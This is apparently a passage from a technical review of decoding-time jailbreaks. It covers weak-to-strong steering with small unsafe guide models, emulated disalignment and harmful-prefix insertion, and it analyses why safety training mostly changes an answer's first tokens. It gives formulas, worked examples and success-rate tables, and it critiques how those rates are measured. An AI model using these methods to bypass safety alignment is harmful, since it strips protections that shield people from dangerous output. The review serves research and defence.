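The products add up to 0.783, and dividing by that total gives the last row. A model that would have refused 95% of the time now begins to comply 92% of the time. In logarithms, the calculation for the complying token is −3.22 + 2.89 = −0.33, and subtracting log 0.783 (−0.24) gives about −0.08, which is log 0.92. The KL divergence of the safe guide from the unsafe one at this position is 2.46.

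It is easier to see what decides the outcome by comparing only the first two tokens. The target prefers refusing to complying by about 24 to 1. The guides cut the refusal by a factor of 18 and raise compliance by a factor of 18, a swing of 324. Compliance therefore ends up ahead by 324 ÷ 23.75, or about 14 to 1. In general,

$$\log\frac{\tilde P(\text{comply})}{\tilde P(\text{refuse})} = \log\frac{P_{\text{target}}(\text{comply})}{P_{\text{target}}(\text{refuse})} + \alpha\left(\log\frac{P_{\text{unsafe}}(\text{comply})}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(\text{refuse})} - \log\frac{P_{\text{safe}}(\text{comply})}{P_{\text{safe}}(\text{refuse})}\right)$$

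The attack succeeds at this token when the guides' swing, scaled by α, outweighs the target's preference for refusing. The size of the target model doesn't appear anywhere. What counts is how lopsided its choice is, so a firmer refusal does help. Suppose a second target gives refusal 0.9989, compliance 0.0001 and everything else 0.001. The same guides then have the following effect on the probability of complying:

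| α | First target | Firmer target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 92% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 99% | 35% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 89% |

With α = 1, the firmer model still refuses almost every time, but the attacker can overcome its firmer refusal at the first token by raising α. Zhao and colleagues report that α = 1 was enough to jailbreak their large models and that higher values could make the answers more harmful.

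Raising α too far can turn the output to nonsense. If two guides' probabilities for some stray token differed by as large a ratio as the two models' did for "NetMessage", setting α = 2 would square that ratio to about 1.4 billion. Multiplying it by a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ gives 4.2 before rescaling, more than any token with a ratio near 1 can reach. To prevent this, Mitchell and colleagues tried setting the ratio to 1 for tokens to which the small fine-tuned model assigned a low probability. At α = 1 this made little difference. Factual errors went from 0.300 per answer to 0.289 at the mildest cut-off and to about 0.35 at the stricter ones.

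The order of the steps matters too. Liu, Sap and colleagues discard the base model's unlikely tokens before applying the guides, so the guides can't bring them back. Zhao and colleagues combine the full distributions first and apply top-k or top-p afterwards. Their attack depends on tokens that ordinary decoding would discard. In the worked example, applying top-p at 0.9 to the target first would leave only the refusal, so the guides would have nothing else to raise.

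### Why the guides' influence fades

The formula and α are the same at every position, but the influence of the guides falls because the ratio between their probabilities moves towards 1.

Later in the same answer, once the text contains the start of a compliant reply, the choice is between three ordinary continuations of a sentence.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
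| Safe guide | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Unsafe guide | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Unsafe ÷ safe | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Result, α = 1 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The KL divergence between the guides is 0.0008, about three thousand times less than at the first token. The steered distribution is therefore nearly the target's own, and at α = 1.5 it would still be 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09. The guides' probabilities differ from the target's by as much as ten points on the first continuation, but both differ in the same way, so dividing one guide's probabilities by the other's cancels the shared difference.

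All three models predict the next token from the same text. Once that text has settled whether the answer will be a refusal, the safe and unsafe small models make similar predictions, so they have little effect on the large model's output. The large model then supplies the content from its own knowledge. Zhao and colleagues compare the arrangement to a tugboat steering a cruise ship.

How much the influence fades depends on the guides. The measured KL curves fall, but even when the average is near zero, the ratio between the guides' probabilities can differ from 1 at some tokens. Bach and colleagues found a late divergence of 0.5 between an aligned model and a base model, and at that level the relative odds of two tokens can still shift by a factor of about 8. A pair of guides with such a large late gap would keep steering, so the rest of the answer could not be attributed to the large model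 alone.

### Emulated disalignment

The weak-to-strong attack requires retraining a small model on harmful examples. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed that step by reversing the safety training of an existing model, extending the theory used by Mitchell and colleagues.

Start with a base model $P_{\text{base}}$ and its aligned version $P_{\text{align}}$. Running the fine-tuning equation backwards gives the reward that turns one into the other:

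$$r_{\text{align}}(q,y) = \log\frac{P_{\text{align}}(y\mid q)}{P_{\text{base}}(y\mid q)} + \log Z(q)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it drops out. If alignment made harmful answers less likely, the log-ratio is low for them and high for safe ones, so it can serve as a safety reward. Zhou and colleagues checked this on a public set of harmful questions, each with a preferred safe reply and a rejected harmful one. In the model families they tested, the log-ratio was higher for the safe replies.

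Now search for the model that makes this reward as small as possible, while staying close to the base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\alpha\, r_{\text{align}}(q,y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}\big)$$

This is the earlier problem with $-\alpha\, r_{\text{align}}$ as the reward, so the solution has the same form:

$$\pi_{\text{disalign}}(y\mid q) \;\propto\; P_{\text{base}}\, \exp\!\left(-\alpha\log\frac{P_{\text{align}}}{P_{\text{base}}}\right) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(y\mid q)^{\,\alpha+1}}{P_{\text{align}}(y\mid q)^{\,\alpha}}$$

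The expression involves no training. It is also the steering formula with the base model as both the target and the unsafe guide, and the aligned model as the safe guide. Liu, Sap and colleagues had already used the same form, with raw scores $(1+\alpha)z - \alpha z^-$, to detoxify GPT-2 without an expert model.

In the three-token example, suppose the base model assigns probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 to refusal, compliance and other, and the aligned model assigns 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. With α = 1, the formula squares the base model's probabilities and divides them by the aligned model's, which gives 0.10, 7.2 and 0.2, or about 0.01, 0.96 and 0.03 after rescaling. The probability of compliance therefore rises from 60% in the base model to 96% in the combination. If a safer aligned model had assigned only 0.005 to compliance and 0.945 to refusal, the result would have been 99.6%. The more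 alignment lowers a token's probability, the more the division raises it, which is the "backfire" in the paper's subtitle.

The reward captures more than its name suggests, so reversing the log-ratio also reverses whatever else chat training changed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the reward on harmless questions should mainly make the answers less helpful.

### Exact for whole answers, approximate for single tokens

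The derivation above is exact for the probabilities of complete answers, but the normaliser $Z(q)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which has far too many terms to compute. Li and colleagues had the same problem with whole-text scores in contrastive decoding and split them into per-token scores. Mitchell and colleagues, and later Zhou and colleagues, apply the formula at each token position and normalise over only the vocabulary.

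The two procedures differ because rescaling at each position takes no account of what comes later. Write $w(y_t)$ for the product at one position before rescaling. The exact probability of the next token, under the whole-answer distribution, is

$$P^*(y_t\mid q,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(y_t)\cdot F(y_{\le t})$$

where $F$ adds up, over every way of finishing the answer from that point, the products of the later $w$ values. Token-by-token decoding drops $F$, which amounts to assuming that it is the same whichever token comes next.

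A two-token answer shows the effect. Suppose the base and aligned models both choose openings A and B with probability 0.5 each. After A, the models agree. After B, the base model gives harmful and harmless continuations probability 0.5 each, while the aligned model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 1, the whole-answer formula raises the probability of B to 74%, because the models differ only after B. Token-by-token decoding leaves it at 50%, because the models don't differ at the first token. After B, both methods choose the harmful continuation 90% of the time, so the harmful answer has a probability of 66% under the exact whole-answer formula and 45% under the token-by-token approximation.

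If the guides differ only at the first few tokens, the later ratios are close to 1, $F$ is nearly the same for every choice, and the approximation loses little. This is a second way that shallow alignment helps these attacks. If safety training affected the whole answer, the token-level approximation would lose more. Zhou and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own failures in a controlled experiment, where the emulated version tended to give short answers and did worse than real harmful training against the most strongly aligned models. They say only that the error has a "loosely bounded regret", meaning that the loss has a proven limit but not a tight one.

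### What the formula assumes

The multiplication pairs up probabilities token by token, so the models have to share a vocabulary. Models from one family usually do. Llama 1, Llama 2 and Alpaca also share one, so Zhou and colleagues could combine models across those three. For models with different vocabularies, Zhao and colleagues point to methods that align one model's tokens with another's, but they didn't test the attack with these methods.

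The attacker also needs the target's probabilities, and the method weakens as fewer of them are available. Liu, Sap and colleagues steered a small GPT-3 model through an interface that returned the 100 most likely tokens, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 52% to 11%, about as low as with GPT-2. With GPT-3.5, Liu, Han and colleagues got only the top five tokens, and they could test only questions with one-token answers because the interface always began a new turn and would not continue a partial answer. Steering raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about recent news from 54.2% to 56.5%. Five tokens are less likely to be enough for a jailbreak than for a choice between A, B, C and D, since an aligned model may fill all five places with ways of refusing.

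The third assumption is that the difference between the guides is the difference the large model would show after the same training:

$$\frac{P_{\text{unsafe, small}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{safe, small}}(y_t)} \;\approx\; \frac{P_{\text{unsafe, large}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{safe, large}}(y_t)}$$

If retraining changed the small and large models' token probabilities by the same ratios at every token, steering with α = 1 would reproduce a retrained large model exactly. Emulated disalignment doesn't need this assumption, because its base and aligned models may be the same size. For the weak-to-strong attack, the assumption has to be tested, and the results depend on what is being transferred. When Liu, Han and colleagues steered the 70B base model with a 7B model trained on code, the combination solved 50.6% of a set of data-science problems. The 7B code model alone solved 53.6%, and a 70B model trained directly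 on code solved 67.6%. *Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* states more generally in its abstract that when the two models' pretrained knowledge differs a lot, the combination can do worse than either model alone.

Refusing is a much simpler behaviour than programming. An attacker needs the two small models to supply only a single preference for agreeing over declining at the start of a response, and any model that has learned to chat can already produce both kinds of opening.

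## Why safety training changes the first tokens most

Small guide models can steer a large one because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. The usual training methods aren't designed to do this. A supervised example contains a whole refusal, sometimes hundreds of tokens long, and the training loss counts every token. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training examples, in how strongly each token changes the model's weights, and in how early an answer becomes certain to be harmful.

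### What the training data leave out

Qi and colleagues point out that standard safety training doesn't specify how far into an answer safety should reach. The people who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't write ones that begin to help with a crime and then refuse mid-sentence, so the examples teach the model to refuse from the first word but not what to do after a harmful opening.

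Reinforcement learning could fill this gap, since the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. But once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises the tokens that follow one. If the model refuses at the first token 999 times in 1,000, only about ten of 10,000 sampled answers could teach it anything about the later tokens of a harmful answer.

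Qi and colleagues illustrate the result with an extreme case. Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The answer then has a probability of 0 × 1 = 0, so the model looks safe in any test where it writes its own first token, but an attacker who supplies that token gets the rest with certainty.

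Preference data may encourage the same shortcut. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, another group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) cut off the responses in preference datasets at various points and trained models on the shortened data. They found that the signal separating preferred answers from rejected ones is often concentrated in the early tokens. A model trained on such data can learn most of the preference by changing how its answers begin.

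### Gradients on text the model can already predict

The refusals used in supervised training include late tokens, which leaves the question of why training on those tokens has so little effect. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on gradients. The gradient of the training loss gives the direction in which to change the weights and how strongly the loss responds. When a model already assigns high probability to the next token, there is little left to improve, so the gradient is small.

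The paper uses "autoregressive consistency" for a model's tendency to continue an answer in the direction it has already taken. Formally, for any small margin ε, there is a position in the text after which the base model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. Lyu and colleagues assume this holds for both refusals and harmful answers.

The argument starts with the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities. When one token already has nearly all the probability, a small change in the scores hardly affects the distribution. Let $A$ be the table that lists how fast each token's probability changes as each token's score changes, and let $p$ be the probability of the token that actually comes next. Then

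$$\|A\|_F^2 \;\le\; 1 - p^2 \;<\; 2\varepsilon$$

where the left side is the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. If $p$ is above 0.99, the sum is below 0.02. With only two possible tokens, raising one score by 0.1 moves its probability by about 2.5 percentage points from an even split, but by only about 0.1 points when the split is 99 to 1.

The weights affect the probabilities only through the scores. If a small change in the weights can change the scores only by a limited amount, as the proof assumes, it can barely move the probabilities at late positions. Late tokens therefore contribute little to the gradient in supervised training.

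Lyu and colleagues show the same for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers. Here the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful. Both answers become predictable after their openings, so their late tokens have small gradients. The first update therefore hardly changes the late positions, which are still predictable at the second update, and the argument repeats with a slightly larger ε at each step.

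The argument matters more for DPO than for supervised training. The late tokens of a refusal can only teach a model how to finish refusing, so larger gradients there wouldn't teach it to stop partway through a harmful answer. DPO does train on harmful answers, and it lowers the probability of each token given the harmful text before it, which is the situation an attacker creates. Small gradients on the late tokens of those answers are a missed chance to make the model safer. DPO's loss also depends on the probability of the whole answer, so training can reduce it by making only the opening of the harmful answer unlikely. As the loss falls, the gradient for that pair of answers shrinks at every position.

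### How well the assumption holds

Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They measured the probability that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each actual next token. The average rises sharply after the first few positions and then levels off at around 0.5, well below the near-certainty that the proof requires. They claim only a "soft" version of the assumption, arguing that 0.5 is high for one exact token because ordinary prose can be worded in many ways.

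The sum of squares in the formula can never exceed 0.25, the value for an even split between two tokens. The bound of 2ε therefore adds information only when ε is below 0.125, which means a next-token probability above 87.5%. At a probability of 0.5, the bound is 1, so it rules out nothing.

In supervised training, the gradient on the correct token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets a hundredth of the maximum gradient, and one with a probability of 0.5 gets half. The late tokens have an average probability of 0.5, so their average gradient is at least half that of the early tokens. There are also many more late tokens, since a refusal can run to over 300 tokens. The early tokens may still dominate, because gradients from different tokens partly cancel, while those from the early tokens point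 the same way, since refusals begin with nearly the same words each time. The proof doesn't cover that possibility.

The theorem for a whole training run also requires a learning rate small enough to keep the late changes within a chosen tolerance, and it assumes that the early positions become well aligned. It therefore doesn't show that one training run would change the early positions enough to align them while keeping the late changes within that tolerance.

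The most direct evidence comes from training a safety-trained model to give harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the gradient size were both much larger at the first few token positions than at later ones. This fits the idea that gradients are small on predictable text, because the opening of a harmful answer is the part that a safety-trained model predicts poorly. The same measurement during safety training would test the account of Lyu and colleagues directly, but they don't report one.

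Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to token position. They argue that early tokens have shorter chains of dependencies and influence every later prediction, so gradients weaken as the answer gets longer. They define a measure of gradient size at each position but report no measurements of it in the main text of their paper. If position were the whole cause, late tokens would be hard to change with any training examples, but Qi and colleagues raised the late divergence with examples in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Predictability explains this better, because a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is very unexpected and so has a large gradient.

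### Where the harm becomes certain

The proof by Lyu and colleagues covers supervised training and DPO. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses the objective behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, which reduces expected harm while penalising divergence from the base model. For any partial answer, let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, averaged over all the ways the model might complete it. Young proves that position $t$ contributes

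$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

to the gradient of expected harm. Here $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$ is the change in the weights that would make the token likelier, and Cov is the covariance, which is zero if $h_t$ is the same for every possible token. A position therefore affects training only if the choice of token there changes how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. Young calls the point after which harm is fully determined the "harm horizon", and positions beyond it contribute nothing.

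The same result follows without gradients from the formula for the best fine-tuned model, which multiplies the base model's probability for each whole answer by $e^{r}$. If every continuation of an opening is equally harmful, they all get the same factor. The factor cancels, so the best model continues exactly as the base model would. Young concludes from this that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well the optimisation works.

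This conclusion depends on the opening completely settling whether the answer is harmful. Suppose that, after a harmful opening, the base model turns back to a refusal 1% of the time, and the judge counts such an answer as harmless. If a harmful answer lowers the reward by 5 units, the best model under the standard objective has $e^5$, or about 148, times higher odds of turning back, which raises the rate from 1% to 60%. Training might still not reach that model because, as Qi and colleagues argue, it so rarely samples a harmful opening. The failure would then come more from the sampling than from the objective.

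The base-model experiment suggests that whether an answer will be harmful is decided gradually, since answers that began with a bare apology were harmful far more often than those where the apology continued with "but I cannot". Young also proves a version of the result that allows for this. It puts an upper limit on the gradient at each position, and the limit is lower when the token there has less influence on expected harm.

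A language model uses the same weights at every position, so training that targets the opening also changes later tokens. Young shows that these side effects are unrelated to harm. An aligned model should therefore differ from its base model late in a harmful answer but be no more likely than the base model to return to a refusal. The late divergence in Llama 3.1 8B seems to fit the first part of this prediction. Young proposes measuring both quantities but doesn't do so.

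If the timing of the decision matters more than position, moving the decision should move the peak in divergence. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request and commit to a decision before replying. Its divergence from an unaligned counterpart is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades, which is hard to explain by position alone. Overwriting the decision made the replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change, so the replies still depended heavily on the decision.

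### A harmful span inside a refusal

If models tend to continue in whatever direction the text has taken, harmful text should redirect an answer at any point. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting off a refusal at a random position, adding a short span from the beginning of a harmful answer, and letting the model continue. On the HEx-PHI instructions, the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time against both Llama-2-7B-Chat and the aligned 9B version of Gemma 2. Longer spans generally worked better, but ten tokens could be enough.

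They also further trained two copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one on ordinary refusals and the other on refusals that follow 50 tokens of a harmful answer, which is a way of making alignment deeper. The table shows how often each attack succeeded when the harmful text came at the start of the answer and when it came inside a refusal.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Ordinary refusals: at the start | Ordinary refusals: inside a refusal | Deeper training: at the start | Deeper training: inside a refusal |
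|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| 50 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| 75 | 81.6% | 83.6% | 13.2% | 27.6% |
| 100 | 84.3% | 85.8% | 20.9% | 34.3% |

For the copy trained on ordinary refusals, the location of the harmful text made almost no difference, so the refusal before it gave no protection. The deeper training helped in both places, but more at the start. Two other models had the same gap after the deeper training. With 25 harmful tokens, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 1.3% at the start and 18.3% inside a refusal, and for Gemma 2 9B it was 7.1% at the start and 13.2% inside a refusal.

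The success rates in the table are probably too high. Lyu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contain no phrase from a list of refusals, so evasive or rambling continuations count, as do those that refuse later. When Qi and colleagues gave the original Llama-2-7B-Chat 40 tokens of a harmful answer, GPT-4 judged 57.0% of the results harmful. Comparisons within the table are more reliable because all the rates use the same test.

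Lyu and colleagues conclude that making alignment deeper is "helpful but incomplete". Training on harmful openings cut the success of 25-token insertions by about three quarters, so much of what the model learned carried over to a situation it hadn't seen. But the remaining gap shows that depth, counted in tokens from the start of the answer, is only part of the problem, because a model can write a long refusal and still be unable to return to it after a few harmful words.

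A defence that protects only the first few tokens would leave the rest of the answer open to decoding attacks, even if the model had already begun to refuse.

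## The weak-to-strong experiments and what their success rates measure

Zhao and colleagues attacked five open-weight models and report success rates of at least 99% on all of them. These rates are the share of answers that contain no refusal phrase. They don't measure how harmful the answers were, or how much of the harm came from the large model rather than the small unsafe one steering it. The paper's harm scores and later work by other groups partly address these questions.

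### Models, baselines and judgements

The targets were the 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2, Vicuna-13B, Baichuan2-13B and InternLM-20B. Zhao and colleagues group Vicuna with Llama and so count three organisations. The guides for each target were 7B models from the same family, so that the vocabularies matched. The harmful examples used to retrain the unsafe guide did not overlap with either test set. The main tests used an α of 1.5 and a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. Each reported rate is an average over three runs with different random seeds.

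For comparison, the researchers ran four attacks on the prompt:

- a string of characters found by the automatic search of Zou and colleagues
- the first five tokens of an answer by the unsafe model, which the target then had to continue
- a request written in a cipher
- a request wrapped in nested fiction

The weak-to-strong experiments also included an attack that changes only the sampling settings. It tries 20 temperatures, 9 values of top-k and 20 values of top-p, and for each question keeps the answer that a scoring function rates highest. Another part of the experiments was retraining some of the target models directly.

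The prompt search was weaker than it could have been, because the researchers searched on two Vicuna models, using 25 harmful behaviours, and reused the resulting string on every target. They assume the attacker has the target's weights, and such an attacker could search on the target itself.

Besides the refusal-phrase test, Zhao and colleagues judged the answers in three ways. The harm score is the output of a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer, with the sign reversed so that less preferred answers score higher. GPT-4 rated a random 30% of the answers from 1 to 5 against Meta's usage policy, where 1 is a refusal or a change of subject, 2 is a warning or general information, and 5 is full compliance. Crowd workers rated 100 answers from 0 to 5.

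The reversed reward measures harm indirectly. People also dislike answers that are badly written or off topic, so a high harm score may partly reflect poor quality.

### The main results

The table gives the AdvBench results for Llama-2-70B-Chat, with the unsafe 7B guide on its own for comparison.

| Method | Success rate | Harm score | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.2% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
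| Reused adversarial string | 56.2% | 3.06 | 3.15 |
| Best of 20 temperatures | 80.3% | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Best of 9 top-k values | 61.9% | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| Best of 20 top-p values | 61.3% | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Weak-to-strong, base model as unsafe guide | 35.7% | 3.11 | 3.36 |
| Weak-to-strong, retrained unsafe guide | 99.2% | 3.90 | 4.07 |
| Unsafe 7B guide alone | 96.5% | 3.36 | 3.47 |

The 70B model failed to refuse about one question in 520 without an attack, and nearly every question under the weak-to-strong attack. On MaliciousInstruct, the attack raised the non-refusal rate from 0% to 100%. The cipher, fiction and five-token opening attacks never exceeded 3.4% on this model, although they reached 24% to 35% on the 13B version.

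The attack is much less effective when the unsafe guide is an unmodified base model, because a base model complies with harmful requests only some of the time. The attack then succeeds on 35.7% of AdvBench questions for the 70B target and 39.8% for the 13B target.

Zhao and colleagues still reached a 74.0% success rate against the 70B model with much smaller guides, which had 1.3 billion parameters and were cut down from Llama 2 7B. They give the weak model's size as 3.7% of the target's parameters, but that figure counts both guides together. They report no harm scores for this test and don't say whether the safe 1.3B guide had any safety training. If it had none, the ratio between the guides would reflect less of the difference between refusing and agreeing, which could partly explain the lower success rate.

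The researchers also compared the attack with retraining the target directly, using three 13B models and both test sets. The attack's success rate was at least as high as retraining's in all six comparisons, and its harm score was higher in five. For Llama 2 13B on MaliciousInstruct, the harm scores were 4.29 for the attack and 3.47 for retraining. Retraining had the higher harm score only for Vicuna on AdvBench, at 4.38 to the attack's 4.31. The amplification factor probably explains much of the attack's advantage, since steering with α = 1 already imitates a retrained large model and these tests used 1.5. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They didn't retrain the 70B model, where avoiding retraining saves the most computation.

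The main tests left out the system prompt, but adding it made little difference. With α = 1, the attack succeeded on 96.5% to 100% of questions for both Llama 2 targets, whether or not the unsafe guide's retraining had included the system prompt. In earlier work cited by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, changing the sampling settings never succeeded when the system prompt was present.

Zhao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to translate 200 questions into Chinese and French, and attacked Llama 2 13B with them. The success rate was 94.5% in Chinese and 95.0% in French, but without the attack it was already 78.5% in Chinese and 38.0% in French. These French answers without the attack had an average harm score of 0.90, lower than the 1.12 for the same model's English answers on AdvBench, which were almost all refusals. Many of the French answers counted as successes were probably refusals that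 the phrase list missed. They don't say whether they translated the list. A related problem appears in one of their printed examples, where Vicuna answers an English question about poisoning with a refusal in Chinese.

Two broader test sets gave similar results. On 330 questions from SALAD-Bench and 450 from SORRY-Bench, Llama 2 13B complied about 13% of the time without the attack and over 96% with it.

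### What the refusal-phrase test counts

Sampling attacks can have high success rates even when their answers receive low harm scores. With the best of 20 temperatures, the attack on the 70B model succeeded on 80.3% of questions, but the average GPT-4 score was 1.75, between the scores for a refusal and a general warning. The best top-k setting gave a 61.9% success rate and an average score of 1.13. GPT-4's scale has only whole numbers, so at least 87% of the rated answers in that setting got the lowest score.

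Part of the reason is that this attack gets many tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula for independent tries that each succeed with probability p:

$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If 8% of answers happened to lack a listed phrase, 20 tries would produce at least one such answer 81% of the time. The tries in the temperature test differ from one another, so this calculation only illustrates the effect.

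Some of the GPT-4 scores can't be plain averages over all answers. Six scores for attacks on the 70B model are between 0.31 and 0.51, although the lowest possible rating is 1. The attack with a base-model guide has a 35.7% success rate and an average score of 3.36, but the average couldn't exceed 2.43 if the other 64.3% of answers were refusals rated 1. Zhao and colleagues may have averaged over successful answers only, or the phrase list may have rejected harmful answers that also contained a disclaimer. The scores are easiest to compare where nearly every answer counts as a success, as with the full attack and the unsafe guide.

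GPT-4's ratings support a high success rate for the full attack, though not necessarily 99%. An average of 4.07 is possible only if at least 69% of the rated answers scored 3 or more, so the phrase test is much less misleading here than for the sampling attacks.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the scoring method affects success rates. They ran eight jailbreaks, not including weak-to-strong, on three small open-weight models with 50 AdvBench requests. They scored the answers once by checking for refusal phrases and once with a Qwen3 model following the rules of StrongREJECT, which gives refusals zero and rates other answers on how specific and convincing they are. Averaged over all attacks and models, the success rate was 68.3% by refusal phrases and 26.8% by StrongREJECT's rules.

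The gap was largest for requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, where the success rate was 96.0% by the phrase test and 2.7% by the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. In two of the 24 combinations of attack and model, however, the judge counted more successes than the phrase test. The researchers did not check the judge against independent human labels.

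*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. One of its two datasets contains 330 answers by GPT-4o mini to jailbreak prompts, with explicit refusals removed. People labelled 73 of them, or 22%, as successful jailbreaks. A test that only checks for refusal phrases would have counted nearly all 330 as successful.

The automated judges did better than that, but still made mistakes. On the other dataset, 400 answers that include refusals, the best judge agreed with people 92.3% of the time and the one following StrongREJECT 89.5%. Judges that ask a language model for one overall verdict did worse. Zhao and colleagues' GPT-4 score is also a single overall rating, so its errors may be similar. Mu points out that each dataset comes from the team that built one of the judges, which may favour that judge.

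Zhao and colleagues checked their measures with crowd workers, who rated 100 answers that the attacked Llama 2 13B gave to MaliciousInstruct. The workers agreed with the phrase test on every answer. But the attack had a 99% success rate on this set, so there were almost no failures on which the two could disagree. The workers could give 0 only for an explicit refusal, which is much the same criterion as the phrase test's. Two workers rated each answer, and the researchers kept the higher rating.

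The workers' harm ratings correlated at 0.43 with the reward model's scores and at 0.47 with GPT-4's, which Zhao and colleagues call "a strong positive correlation". GPT-4's scores therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ratings (0.47² ≈ 0.22). This correlation is enough to tell a refusal from a detailed answer, but it is weak support for ranking two methods that differ by half a point.

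### How much the large model adds

The unsafe 7B guide alone had a 96.5% success rate on AdvBench and 99.0% on MaliciousInstruct, so an attacker who only wants an answer without a refusal hardly needs the large model. The reason to steer a larger model is to get better answers, which success rates can't measure. The table compares the AdvBench harm scores of the unsafe guide and the attacked targets.

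| Target | Success rate before attack | Harm score before attack | Harm score, unsafe 7B alone | Harm score under attack | GPT-4 score, unsafe 7B alone | GPT-4 score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.3% | 1.12 | 3.36 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 3.84 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.2% | 0.77 | 3.36 | 3.90 | 3.47 | 4.07 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 67.7% | 2.47 | 4.69 | 4.82 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1% | 3.51 | 4.89 | 4.99 | 3.87 | 4.54 |
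| Vicuna 13B | 85.0% | 2.81 | not reported | 4.31 | not reported | 4.23 |

Three of the five target models were barely safe by this test even before the attack, which raised the success rate on InternLM by only eight points. The large increases were on the two Llama 2 models, so the evidence that the attack defeats strong safety training comes mainly from those two.

The attacked models mostly received higher harm scores than the unsafe guide, but the size of the gap depends on the judge. GPT-4 scored the attacked models 0.37 to 0.70 points higher. The reward model gave the Llama targets about half a point more, but Baichuan and InternLM only 0.13 and 0.10 more. On MaliciousInstruct, it gave the attacked InternLM a slightly lower score than its guide, 4.86 against 4.93. GPT-4 rated only about 30 of each model's 100 answers on MaliciousInstruct.

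If the large model's ability made the answers more harmful, a 70B target should give more harmful answers than a 13B one, but the difference is small. The harm score rises from 3.85 to 3.90 on AdvBench and from 4.29 to 4.30 on MaliciousInstruct. The increase is larger on SALAD-Bench (3.11 to 3.32) and SORRY-Bench (2.82 to 2.97), where the reported uncertainty on each score is 0.12 to 0.14. GPT-4's scores also rise, by 0.23 on AdvBench and 0.13 on MaliciousInstruct. Either the extra ability matters little for these questions or the judges can't detect it.

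Amplification is another possible source of the higher scores. Suppose the target were the safe 7B guide itself. With α = 1, the safe guide's probabilities would cancel and the result would be exactly the unsafe guide. With α = 1.5, the result would be

$$\tilde P \;\propto\; P_{\text{safe}}\left(\frac{P_{\text{unsafe}}}{P_{\text{safe}}}\right)^{1.5} = \frac{P_{\text{unsafe}}^{\,1.5}}{P_{\text{safe}}^{\,0.5}}$$

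which exaggerates whatever the retraining changed, without any large model. Zhao and colleagues found that a higher α raised the harm scores of both the 13B and the 70B targets. A 7B target steered with α = 1.5 would show how much of the gain over the unsafe guide comes from amplification alone, but their results tables don't include one.

To show that the large model doesn't merely copy the unsafe model that guides it, Zhao and colleagues measured how similar the two models' answers were. For the 70B model, BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for shared words and short phrases, was 0.16 on AdvBench and 0.21 on MaliciousInstruct. They compare these scores with 0.3, which is commonly taken to indicate reasonable similarity in translation. A second measure, which compares the meaning of whole texts, gave 0.79 and 0.86. The answers therefore differ in wording but are close in meaning.

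Low overlap rules out copying but doesn't show that the extra content came from the large model's knowledge. Two unsafe models of the same size might overlap just as little, but Zhao and colleagues don't make that comparison. In the two examples they print for several models, the attacked 13B and 70B targets begin with nearly the same sentences, which differ from the unsafe guide's. This suggests that the guides and α shaped the start of the answer more than the target's size did.

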